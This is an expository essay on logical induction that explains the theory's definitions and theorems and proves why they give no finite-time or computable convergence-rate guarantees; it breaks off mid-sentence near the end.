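# Why logical induction gives no finite-time or convergence-rate guarantees

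## What logical induction promises, and how it measures time

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, proposes a single test for such a reasoner and constructs an algorithm that passes it. The paper proves that any reasoner that passes the test has many desirable properties. For example, its probabilities converge, it assigns high probability to theorems before their proofs are found, and it gives sensible odds on digits that look random. These guarantees concern the long run, and none of them specifies when the property will hold.

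### A shortage of computing time

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts with the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth, even though the digit isn't random. Anyone who knows what π is already has all the information that determines the digit, and lacks only the computing time to work it out.

Thinking alone reduces this kind of uncertainty, unlike ordinary uncertainty. A slide deck by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, also titled *Logical Induction*, compares two claims. The probability that an unseen ten-sided die shows a 7 is 10 per cent, whether one thinks for a minute, a day or an eternity. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 also starts at 10 per cent, but in their illustration it falls to 1 per cent after a day of calculation and ends at 0.

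Standard probability theory cannot model the √10 case. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then every statement implies it, including "1+1=2", so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. The same argument applies to every digit, so the reasoner must already know them all.

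The usual defence of those laws is the Dutch book argument. A reasoner who breaks them will accept a package of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is unreasonably demanding for mathematical claims, since a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Logical induction uses a weaker bookie. The bets must come from a reasonably fast program, and the reasoner fails only if that program can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited sum.

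### The definitions

Five notions go into the criterion, and everything later depends on them.

A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that outputs a finite set $D_n$ of proved sentences on each day $n$. Sentences are never withdrawn, so $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$. The process resembles a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most $n$ characters.

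A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$ The price $P_n(\varphi)$ is a rational number between 0 and 1, paid on day $n$ for a share that returns one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. It represents the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a very large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The reasoner has to fill in the cells explicitly because being able to work something out is different from knowing it. For example, a person who understands what an even number is still has to count to find out whether a long sum of ones is even.

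A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares of sentences each day. Its order on day $n$ can depend on the prices up to and including that day's. An order might be "buy three shares of φ, sell two of ψ", which costs 60 cents if φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30. The trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can output its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

Orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence χ might be true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, the market could not settle on a price. If the trader instead shifts smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

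A trader's *plausible worth* is the combined value of its cash and shares in a truth assignment that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. On day $n$, these are the assignments that respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in $D_n$ true. There are usually many such assignments, so a trader has a range of plausible worths on any one day.

A trader can be in profit across that entire range without owning shares in any sentence that will ever be proved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader spends five dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, every surviving assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars and the trader is up at least five.

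To *exploit* a market is to trade so that plausible worth, taken over all days, has a floor but no ceiling. Write $T_i$ for the trader's order on day $i$ and $W(\cdot)$ for value in a truth assignment $W$. The set in question is

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \,\Big\}$$

and the trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above.

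A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm, LIA, searches each day for prices at which a growing mixture of traders can make almost no profit. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives essentially the same definition ten years later.

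### Fifty cents for a certainty

The paper describes a market that fails the logical induction criterion by pricing "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose, for illustration, that the deductive process first releases "1+1=2" on day 100.

| Day | Shares held | Dollars spent | Worth if the sentence is true | Worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
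| 99 | 99 | 49.50 | +49.50 | −49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | no longer possible |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.00 | +500.00 | no longer possible |

Until day 100, some surviving truth assignments make the sentence false, and in those the trader loses 50 cents a day. The trader's lowest plausible worth is −$49.50, on day 99. After the proof arrives, only assignments that make the sentence true survive, and in those the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the market because its plausible worth is bounded below but not above.

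If the market instead corrects its price to one dollar on day 1,000,000 and keeps it there, the trader's profit stops growing at 499,999.50 dollars. Because that profit is bounded, the trader does not exploit the market, even though the market kept the price at 50 cents for 999,900 days after the proof appeared. The criterion distinguishes finite losses from infinite ones, but it does not distinguish between finite losses of different sizes.

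### Convergence and provability induction

Two theorems carry most of what follows. Both hold for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm produces it.

*Convergence*: for each sentence φ, the prices $P_1(\varphi), P_2(\varphi), \dots$ approach a limit. Suppose they did not. Then for some level $p$ and some margin ε the price would drop below $p-\varepsilon$ and climb above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often, and a trader could buy a share at each low, sell it at each high, and gain at least $2\varepsilon$ per round trip. By never holding more than one share at a time, the trader keeps its possible losses limited while its gains mount up for ever, which the criterion forbids. (The full proof smooths the buying and selling so that the orders are continuous.)

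A sentence's probability converges to 1 if the underlying theory proves the sentence, to 0 if the theory refutes it, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory does neither.

Convergence alone is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could assign every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 only when a proof is found. Its probability for each theorem would converge to the correct value, but it would never predict a theorem before seeing the proof. Logical induction is interesting because it rules out this kind of reasoner.

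A sequence of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ is efficiently computable if some program can write down $\varphi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. *Provability induction* is the property that if every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1. These prices form a diagonal in the spreadsheet, with the first sentence on the first day, the second on the second, and so on. If every sentence in the sequence is refutable, the diagonal prices tend to 0.

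For the proof, suppose the diagonal price fell below $1-\varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to establish that sentence, earn at least $\varepsilon$, and only then buy again. It would never have more than one dollar at risk, and its total profit would grow without bound, so again it would exploit the market.

The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes vastly longer on each successive input, and there is no general proof that its outputs are always in this range. The sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but confirming it requires running the program until it finishes, which might happen on day $2^n$ or far later. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th such sentence on day $n$ nevertheless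 tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy reading Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas and starting to believe new ones immediately after enough earlier ones have been verified.

A similar guarantee applies to late digits of π. Suppose no efficient method, even one that can consult the market's prices, does better than chance at picking out the sevens in a sequence of very late digits. Then the diagonal price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 per cent, the intuitive probability.

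Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns probabilities $p_n$ to sentences $\varphi_n$ *in a timely manner* if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a day $N$ such that $|P_n(\varphi_n) - p_n| < \varepsilon$ on every day $n$ after $N$. "Timely" here means that, once $N$ has passed, the market prices the $n$th sentence well by day $n$, without waiting for a proof. As they point out, the definition doesn't limit how large $N$ may be.

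### What a day costs

All these statements measure time in days, where a day is one step of the market's computation. The theory doesn't limit how much computation a step may take. The traders have to run in polynomial time, but the market only has to be computable, so $P_n$ must appear after some finite number of operations, and that number may grow with $n$ as fast as any computable function. In LIA the reasoner has more computing power each day than it had the day before. LIA also has no single running time, because the amount of computation depends heavily on the order in which a programmer lists the traders and the rational numbers.

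The numbering of the days is also a matter of choice. Take any logical inductor, keep only every hundredth price list and every hundredth set of proved sentences, and renumber the remaining days from 1. The result is still a logical inductor over the thinned-out deductive process, because any trader who exploited it could have exploited the original by trading only on the days that were kept. A price that used to settle on day 50,000 now settles on day 500, but reaching it takes just as much computation. Knowing that a price is right by day 500 therefore tells us little unless we also know how much computation each day involves.

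Provability induction also covers sentences further along the sequence than the day number. If $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \dots$ is efficiently computable, then so is $\varphi_1, \varphi_4, \varphi_9, \dots$, so the price of $\varphi_{n^2}$ on day $n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The same holds for other polynomial speed-ups, though each new sequence has its own unknown $N$.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect that the more computation an inductor spends on each day, the fewer days its prices will take to converge. They proposed measuring this trade-off as an open problem.

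### Settling time, error count and regret

Someone who asks how fast a logical inductor learns could want any of three different numbers. An invented example distinguishes them. Every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, so the correct diagonal price is always 1, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The market prices the day's sentence at 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, and at 1 on every other day.

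The *settling time* is the last day on which the price is wrong by more than ε, which here is day 1,000,000. Anyone who must rely on a price on a particular day needs this number, because every later price is wrong by at most ε. The definition applies to both a single sentence and a diagonal.

The *error count* is the number of days on which the price is wrong by more than ε, which is 7 in this example. The error count never exceeds the settling time, so a bound on the settling time also bounds the error count. But a bound on the error count does not bound the settling time. If the last error came on day $10^{100}$ instead of day 1,000,000, the error count would still be 7. Someone who knows only that the market will make seven errors, and has seen six, cannot tell when the seventh will come.

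*Regret* is a forecaster's total loss after $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best rival in a comparison class. It is the standard measure of performance in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies forecasters who predict, see the answer and predict again. Suppose the loss on each day is the squared gap between price and truth. Each mistake in the example then adds 0.25 to the market's loss, and the seven together add 1.75. A rival who always answers 1 has no loss, so the market's regret against a class containing that rival is 1.75 from day 1,000,000 onwards.

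Regret is measured relative to the rivals, so it can differ greatly from the error count and the settling time. For example, a forecaster might give 10 per cent each day to the claim that a different late digit of π is a 7. Each forecast is off by either 0.1 or 0.9. At a tolerance of 0.05, every forecast is wrong, so the error count grows forever and there is no settling time. But if the best rival in the class also gives 10 per cent every day, the regret is zero.

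Provability induction guarantees that, for every tolerance, the diagonal has a finite settling time and therefore a finite error count. The convergence theorem guarantees the same for a single sentence, with error measured from the limiting price. Neither theorem gives a number for either quantity.

In the introduction to the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that their algorithm's properties hold only in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", and called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In the discussion section they described it as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". Nate Soares, one of the five authors, called it "theoretical rather than practical" when announcing the work in MIRI's *New paper* (2016). The short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant,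 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), repeats the caveat about convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out but that still shaped practical techniques for combining the advice of many predictors.

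## Checking what a theorem says about a given day

Suppose someone has run a logical inductor for 1,000 days and wants to rely on a price from day 1,000. The 2016 paper contains dozens of theorems about logical inductors, and anyone can check what a given theorem implies for that day in two steps. The first is to write out the theorem's quantifiers, its "for every" and "there is" clauses, in order. The second is to replace the first $N$ days of prices with nonsense and see whether the theorem still holds.

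### Writing out the quantifiers

Many of the paper's theorems use the symbol $\eqsim_n$, where $x_n \eqsim_n y_n$ means that the difference between $x_n$ and $y_n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. In this notation provability induction is just $P_n(\varphi_n) \eqsim_n 1$. Written out, for a given logical inductor and a given efficiently computable sequence of theorems, it becomes

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall n > N : \quad |P_n(\varphi_n) - 1| < \varepsilon .$$

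The order matters. $N$ comes after the market, the deductive process, the sequence and the tolerance, so it may depend on all four. The definition of "timely manner" has the same form, with a target $p_n$ in place of 1. A convergence rate for logical inductors in general would need a different order, with the function that turns ε into a day coming before the market:

$$\exists f \;\; \forall P \;\; \forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall n > f(\varepsilon) : \quad |P_n(\varphi_n) - 1| < \varepsilon .$$

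Someone with a price from day 1,000 needs to know whether 1,000 is greater than $N$. Provability induction leaves that open.

Theorems about the limiting price of a fixed sentence, $P_\infty(\varphi)$, constrain the prices on a given day even less. Limit coherence, for example, is the theorem that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the theory proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then $P_\infty(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) = P_\infty(\varphi) + P_\infty(\psi)$. But on day 1,000 the same market may price φ at 0.7, ψ at 0.6 and "φ or ψ" at 0.2.

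Some limit theorems contain a formula that is easy to mistake for a finite bound. The paper's "Occam bounds" are an example. There is a constant $C > 0$ such that every sentence the theory does not refute has

$$P_\infty(\varphi) \ge C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)},$$

where $\kappa(\varphi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. The formula puts a floor under the limiting price, and the price on day 1,000 can still be 0.

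Diagonal theorems concern the $n$th sentence on day $n$, so they at least refer to particular days. For example, suppose that for three efficiently computable sequences of sentences, the theory proves for each $n$ that exactly one of the three $n$th sentences is true. The sum of their prices on day $n$ then tends to 1, but on day 1,000 it may be anything from 0 to 3.

Another diagonal theorem, persistence of knowledge, covers later days as well. If the limiting price of $\varphi_n$ gets close to an efficiently computable target $p_n$ as $n$ grows, then

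$$\sup_{m \ge n} |P_m(\varphi_n) - p_n| \eqsim_n 0 .$$

For every $n$ past some $N$, the price of $\varphi_n$ is within ε of its target on day $n$ and every day after. To apply this to $\varphi_{1000}$, we need to know that 1,000 is past $N$. If it is not, $\varphi_{1000}$ may have a bad price on day 1,000 and keep it for a very long time. The only remaining guarantee is that its price eventually converges.

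### Averages and calibration

With averages the quantifiers themselves can change order. Let $t_i$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it, and let

$$B_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \le n} \big(P_i(\varphi_i) - t_i\big)$$

be the market's average bias up to day $n$. *Recurring unbiasedness* is the theorem that 0 is a limit point of this sequence, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory can decide. (The full theorem also allows weighted averages, which can single out part of the sequence.) Written out, it is

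$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall N \;\; \exists n > N : \quad |B_n| < \varepsilon .$$

The day $n$ now follows "there is", so the theorem guarantees that after any given day there is a later one on which the average bias is small. It does not guarantee that the average bias eventually stays small.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how bad this can look. They group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster claims that the same extremely late digit of π is even. If nobody can predict such digits efficiently, a logical inductor's diagonal price for these sentences tends to 0.5, the sensible price. Suppose the price is 0.5 from the start, the first three clusters turn out false, and the next three turn out true, false and true.

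| Day | Share of sentences true so far | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 222 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,111 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11,111 | 0.09 | +0.41 |
| 20,222 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 111,111 | 0.91 | −0.41 |

The average bias returns to 0 in each new cluster and then moves away again. In the cluster of 10,000 sentences that runs from day 1,112 to day 11,111, it is within 0.1 of zero on only 833 days. If the clusters grew faster, such days would be even rarer, and the theorem would still hold.

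If the average bias converges, its limit must be 0, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some unspecified $N$ after which the average stays within $\varepsilon$ of 0. The paper proves convergence for averages over sentences spaced so far apart that a polynomial-time machine can work out each answer before the market prices the next sentence. Even when the average converges, you can learn little about a single price from it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the sentences are true, a market that prices them all at 0.5 has an average bias of 0, although every price is 0.5 away from the truth. And a price of 0 for a true sentence on day 1,000 shifts the average by only a thousandth.

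Calibration results have the same weakness. Suppose the diagonal price falls infinitely often within some range, say 0.75 to 0.85. (The theorem blurs the edges of the range to keep the trades continuous.) The share of those sentences that are true then either converges to a limit in the range or, if it doesn't converge, has a limit point there. This is consistent with the market having made only three forecasts of 80 per cent by day 1,000, all of them about false sentences.

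Good calibration is also easy to fake, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. A forecaster that has given 80 per cent to 100 sentences, of which only 70 were true, can fix its record without learning anything by giving 80 per cent to another 50 that it knows are true. Its record is then 120 out of 150, exactly 80 per cent.

The theorems about logical inductors give no error margins for frequencies and averages, unlike statistical results about finite samples. A pollster who questions 1,000 people at random can state in advance that the result will be within about three percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. That margin depends on random sampling, whereas the theorems assume very little about how the true and false sentences are arranged.

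### Spoiling the first N days

The first step shows that these theorems give no value for $N$, but leaves open the possibility that a cleverer proof could. The second step rules out that possibility for logical inductors in general, using another theorem from the paper, *closure under finite perturbations*: if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

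Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of taking a logical inductor and setting the price of every sentence to 0 on day 23. The result is still a logical inductor. The example comes from their discussion of Cromwell's rule, which advises against complete certainty about anything except logical truths. A logical inductor can break this rule on any given day. For instance, it may assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, as long as it eventually corrects the mistake.

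The proof converts any trader who exploits one market into a trader who exploits the other. Let $P$ be the original market and $Q$ the spoiled one, where the two agree on every day after day $N$. Suppose $P$ is a logical inductor but some efficiently computable trader $T$ exploits $Q$.

Sending $T$ into the original market unchanged can fail, because $T$'s orders may depend on old prices forever. For example, $T$ might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. If that price was 0.6 in the original market $P$ and 0 in the spoiled market $Q$, then $T$ buys 0.6 shares a day in $P$ and none in $Q$, so the difference between its two portfolios never stops growing.

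We can fix this by giving the trader what Garrabrant and colleagues call "false reports". We form a new trader $T'$ by replacing each reference in $T$'s formulas to a price from the first $N$ days with $Q$'s price for the same sentence on the same day. From day $N+1$ onwards, $T'$ places the same orders in $P$ as $T$ places in $Q$, and it pays the same prices, because the two markets agree from then on.

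The two traders' fortunes therefore differ only because of trades in the first $N$ days. Each share they bought or sold in that period can change a trader's worth by at most a dollar. If the two of them traded $K$ shares in all, then for every day $n$ and every truth assignment $W$,

$$\Big|\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(Q)\Big) - W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T'_i(P)\Big) \Big| \le K .$$

The plausible worth of $T$ is bounded below but not above. A shift of at most $K$ dollars changes neither property, so $T'$ exploits $P$. This contradicts the assumption that $P$ is a logical inductor. The same argument with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged proves the other direction.

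One step needs a restriction that the paper leaves out. $T'$ has to carry the replaced prices inside its own program and still run in polynomial time. This works if each altered day has only finitely many nonzero prices (possibly none), as every day of LIA does. But the paper's definition of a market also allows a single day to have infinitely many nonzero prices. Such a day could contain the answers to infinitely many hard questions, and traders could keep copying from it forever, so altering that one day could turn a logical inductor into a market that a trader exploits. The examples below use only days with finitely many nonzero prices.

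Garrabrant and colleagues also use the theorem when they prove that a logical inductor can take on a new axiom. The proof divides by the axiom's price, which fails if the price is 0, so they reset the price on the finitely many days when it is too low. By the theorem, the repaired market is a logical inductor if and only if the original was.

### Zero for the first $10^{100}$ days

The same theorem allows much worse changes to the prices. A program could give every sentence a price of 0 on each of the first $10^{100}$ days and give LIA's prices from then on. It would be barely longer than LIA's own program, and its output would be a logical inductor.

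For the first $10^{100}$ days these prices are useless. Shares of "1+1=2" and its negation both cost nothing, so anyone can take one of each and be certain to receive a dollar. On a sequence of theorems, the market does badly on all the measures introduced earlier. Its settling time and error count are both at least $10^{100}$. After $10^{100}$ rounds with squared loss, its regret against a forecaster that always answers 1 is $10^{100}$, the largest possible. Provability induction still holds for this market, with an $N$ of at least $10^{100}$.

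Any other number could replace $10^{100}$. It is easy to misstate what follows, because two similar sentences have opposite truth values:

- For every $N$, there is a logical inductor whose prices are all 0 up to day $N$. (True.)
- There is a logical inductor whose prices, for every $N$, are all 0 up to day $N$. (False.)

The second sentence describes a market that prices everything at 0 for ever. A trader exploits it by taking a free share of "1+1=2" every day. So every logical inductor eventually becomes useful, but there is no day by which all of them have.

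Therefore no function of the sentence and the tolerance, computable or not, bounds the settling time of every logical inductor. Given any proposed bound for "1+1=2", one can take a logical inductor and make its prices wrong through the day of that bound, and the altered copy still meets the logical induction criterion. For a particular logical inductor, the settling times exist, but no program can compute them in general. A finite bound for LIA has to use details of that algorithm, because the altered copy meets the criterion too.

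### What a record of prices can prove

No one can tell from the prices a market posts on days 1 to $N$, a finite list each day, whether it is a logical inductor, however large $N$ is. If the market posts LIA's prices from day $N+1$ on, it is computable and differs from LIA on only finitely many days, so it is a logical inductor. If it instead posts 0 for every sentence from then on, it is still computable, but a trader can exploit it by collecting free shares of "1+1=2".

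A market's price record can't show whether it is a logical inductor, whether it priced a million theorems at 1 long before anyone proved them or priced them all at 0. A good record is evidence of the forecaster's skill so far, and a user may reasonably care more about that than about the criterion. But to establish that a market is a logical inductor, someone has to reason about the program that produces the prices, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for LIA.

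### Why any finite profit is allowed

All of this follows because only unbounded profit counts as exploitation under the criterion, as the 50-cent market illustrated. A guarantee about a given day would need a specific limit on profit. In the market that posts zeros for $10^{100}$ days, a trader can collect $10^{100}$ free shares of "1+1=2", each worth a dollar once the proof arrives, and this does not violate the criterion.

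Changing the limit on traders' running time doesn't help. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that admitting only traders that run in time proportional to $n^2$ would give less capable inductors that run faster. But the spoiling argument works for any class of traders whose programs can contain a finite list of numbers.

A more direct repair would be to require that no trader who risks at most one dollar ever gains more than a fixed amount, say $1,000. The market of zeros would fail this test, but so would every other computable market, at least if the deductive process eventually proves everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

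To see why, we can make one version of the previous section's self-referential sentence for each day, so that $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. The market is a fixed program, so each $\chi_n$ has a definite answer, which the deductive process will eventually release. A trader's program can contain the correct answers for ten of these days, spaced so widely that each answer is released before the next bet. The trader starts with a budget of one dollar. On each of the ten days, it trades two shares for every dollar it has, buying if $\chi_n$ is true and selling if it is false. If $\chi_n$ is true, each share costs less than 50 cents and pays a dollar. If it is false, the trader sells each share for at least 50 cents and owes nothing. Each bet at least doubles the trader's money, so after ten bets it has at least $1,024.

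However high the cap, a trader with a long enough list of answers will exceed it. Each such trader still makes only a finite profit, because its list ends. A market can therefore only meet caps that vary from trader to trader, and LIA does meet caps of that kind.

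## Proving that no general settling time can be computed

No deadline holds for every logical inductor, because anyone can make the first $N$ days of an inductor's prices wrong, for any $N$, and the result is still a logical inductor. A particular inductor, such as LIA with every detail filled in, has a fixed program, so each theorem and tolerance have a last day on which the price is off by more than that tolerance. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary sentence and always return a day after which the price stays within the tolerance if the sentence is a theorem. Their proof turns any such algorithm into a test for provability, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists.

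### The claim

Take a logical inductor $P$ over a consistent theory Γ that can represent computable functions. Roughly, this means that whenever a program always finishes, Γ proves the correct output for each input. Peano arithmetic qualifies. Let $f$ be a function that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day, which we can call the deadline, such that

$$\text{if } \Gamma \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } P_n(\varphi) > 1-\varepsilon \text{ for all } n > f(\varphi, \varepsilon).$$

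Proposition 5.5.1 of the 2016 paper states that $f$ is not computable.

The condition on $f$ is weak. Its deadlines may be far later than necessary, as long as none is too early. For unprovable sentences, $f$ must still return a number, but it can be any number.

### Non-dogmatism

The proof uses a theorem called *non-dogmatism* to recognise sentences that Γ does not prove. The theorem states that the limiting price $P_\infty(\varphi)$ is below 1 if Γ does not prove φ, and above 0 if Γ does not refute φ.

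For the first half, suppose φ has no proof but its price tends to 1. A trader sells one share of φ when the price passes 1/2, a second when it passes 3/4, a third when it passes 7/8, and so on. A seller owes a dollar if φ is true, so these sales risk at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which never add up to more than a dollar. Since the price tends to 1, it passes every threshold and the trader never stops selling. Since φ has no proof, on every day some surviving truth assignment makes φ false, and in that assignment the trader keeps all the proceeds. After 1,000 sales, that puts it at least \$999 ahead. The trader's plausible worth is bounded below but not above, so it exploits the market. (The full proof spreads each sale over a small range of prices to keep the orders continuous.) For the second half, the trader buys at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

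If Γ neither proves nor refutes φ, this trader never collects any money. Its profit exists only in truth assignments that are never ruled out. That profit still counts under the logical induction criterion, so the market must keep some doubt about φ.

The upper Occam bound keeps the limiting price of an unprovable sentence at or below $1 - C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, but for a long sentence this bound may be extremely close to 1. The proof of the proposition therefore has to use smaller and smaller tolerances.

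### Two searches in parallel

Suppose a computable $f$ did exist. Given any sentence φ, run two searches side by side, a step of one and then a step of the other:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Look for a whole number $b$ and a day $n$ after the deadline $f(\varphi, 1/b)$ on which $P_n(\varphi) \le 1 - 1/b$. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

A program can run both searches because $f$ and the market are computable. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does, because $f$ guarantees that no price after the deadline is below $1 - 1/b$. If φ is not provable, the first search runs forever. But by non-dogmatism the limiting price is below $1 - 1/b$ for some $b$, so from some day on every price is below that bound, and the second search finds one after the deadline. Either way, the program halts and correctly decides whether φ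 is provable. No program can do this for every sentence in a theory like Γ, so no computable $f$ exists.

### A program that may never halt

Let φ be the sentence "program M halts", and assume that Γ proves only true statements about whole numbers. If M halts, we can write out the record of its run as a proof of φ, and the first search finds it. If M runs forever, φ is false, so Γ cannot prove it.

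Suppose M does run for ever, Γ is too weak to prove this, and the price of φ drifts up towards 0.97. With some invented deadlines, the second search might go like this:

| Tolerance | Deadline | Price on the next day | Could φ be provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.02 | 300,000 | 0.97 | no |

If φ were provable, its price would be above 0.98 on every day after day 300,000. A price of 0.97 on day 300,001 would therefore show that M never halts, although Γ cannot prove it. A program that computed correct deadlines would let us solve the halting problem, the task of telling for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

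For such an M, a real logical inductor's price for "M halts" does not tend to 0, by non-dogmatism. But Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that, for any computable function $h$, the price on day $n$ of "M halts within $h(n)$ steps" does tend to 0. Provability induction applies to these sentences because Γ can refute each one with a proof that traces M for the stated number of steps. This theorem, too, gives no bound on when the prices become small.

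### What the proposition leaves open

For one sentence and one tolerance, the settling time is a number, so some program prints it. The same is true of any finite list of settling times, such as those for the million shortest theorems, though nobody may know which program is the right one. The proposition rules out a single method that covers all sentences, but it doesn't show that any particular price on day 1,000 is unreliable.

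For a single theorem φ, one can even prove a rate. Once the proof has appeared, on day $s$ say, a trader can buy $2^n$ shares of φ on every day $n$. This is an efficiently computable order, because a number that size takes only about $n$ binary digits to write. The trader risks nothing, since each share costs at most a dollar and is worth a dollar in every surviving truth assignment. It gains $2^n(1-P_n(\varphi))$ on day $n$, and the criterion requires its total gain to stay below some constant $C$. So

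$$1 - P_n(\varphi) \le \frac{C}{2^n} \qquad \text{for all } n \ge s,$$

and the settling time is at most the larger of $s$ and $\log_2(C/\varepsilon)$. Halving the tolerance adds at most one day to this bound. The catch is in $s$ and $C$, which depend on φ and on the market. In the market that posts zeros for its first $10^{100}$ days, $C$ is at least $2^{10^{100}}$ for "1+1=2". If a program could bound both $s$ and $C$ for every sentence, it would give a computable $f$, so no program can.

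Deadlines are also possible for a class of sentences whose proofs have a known maximum length. In principle, one can identify Γ's theorems within such a class by checking every possible proof up to that length. The two searches would then decide something already decidable, so no contradiction follows. A claim about a given digit of π belongs to such a class, since one can bound in advance how long the calculation takes. The same goes for entire decidable theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication.

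A small change to LIA produces an inductor that meets such deadlines. On each day $n$, the modified algorithm fixes the price of every sentence in $D_n$ at 1 and searches only over the remaining prices. A trader who buys or sells one of these sentences pays or receives a dollar for something worth a dollar in every truth assignment consistent with $D_n$, so the trader gains nothing, and the rest of the proof that LIA is a logical inductor still works. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains the theorems with proofs of at most $n$ characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof has 5,000 characters has a price of 1 from day 5,000 at the latest.

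With this inductor, a program could compute a correct deadline for every theorem by searching for a proof and reporting its length. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the program searches forever when given an unprovable sentence. The program is also little use to someone who wants to rely on a price before there is a proof.

Provability induction concerns that situation, but no program can compute a general deadline for its diagonal prices either. Suppose a program could take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences and return a day after which, if the sentences are all theorems, the diagonal price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. For any sentence φ, the sequence φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, and its diagonal price on day $n$ is $P_n(\varphi)$. The program would therefore give a deadline for every individual sentence, contradicting the proposition.

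Bounding the number of errors instead of the date of the last one does not avoid the problem, even though an error count can be far smaller than a settling time. Suppose a program could compute a number $g(\varphi, \varepsilon)$ such that the price of φ, if φ is provable, is at or below $1-\varepsilon$ on at most $g(\varphi, \varepsilon)$ days. The second search could then count the prices at or below $1-1/b$, instead of looking for a late one, and answer "not provable" once there are more than $g(\varphi, 1/b)$ of them. For some $b$, an unprovable sentence has infinitely many such prices, so the count eventually passes the limit, and again the program decides provability. A computable bound on the error count must therefore use further information, such as the day on which the proof appears, and LIA does have a bound of that kind.

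### Faster than every computable function

The longest settling time among sentences of at most $L$ characters that Γ proves or refutes, at a tolerance of, say, 0.1, eventually exceeds $g(L)$ as $L$ grows, for every computable function $g$, including $2^L$ and $10^{10^L}$.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence like those that defeat a fixed cap on profits. For each $L$, let $G_L$ be the sentence

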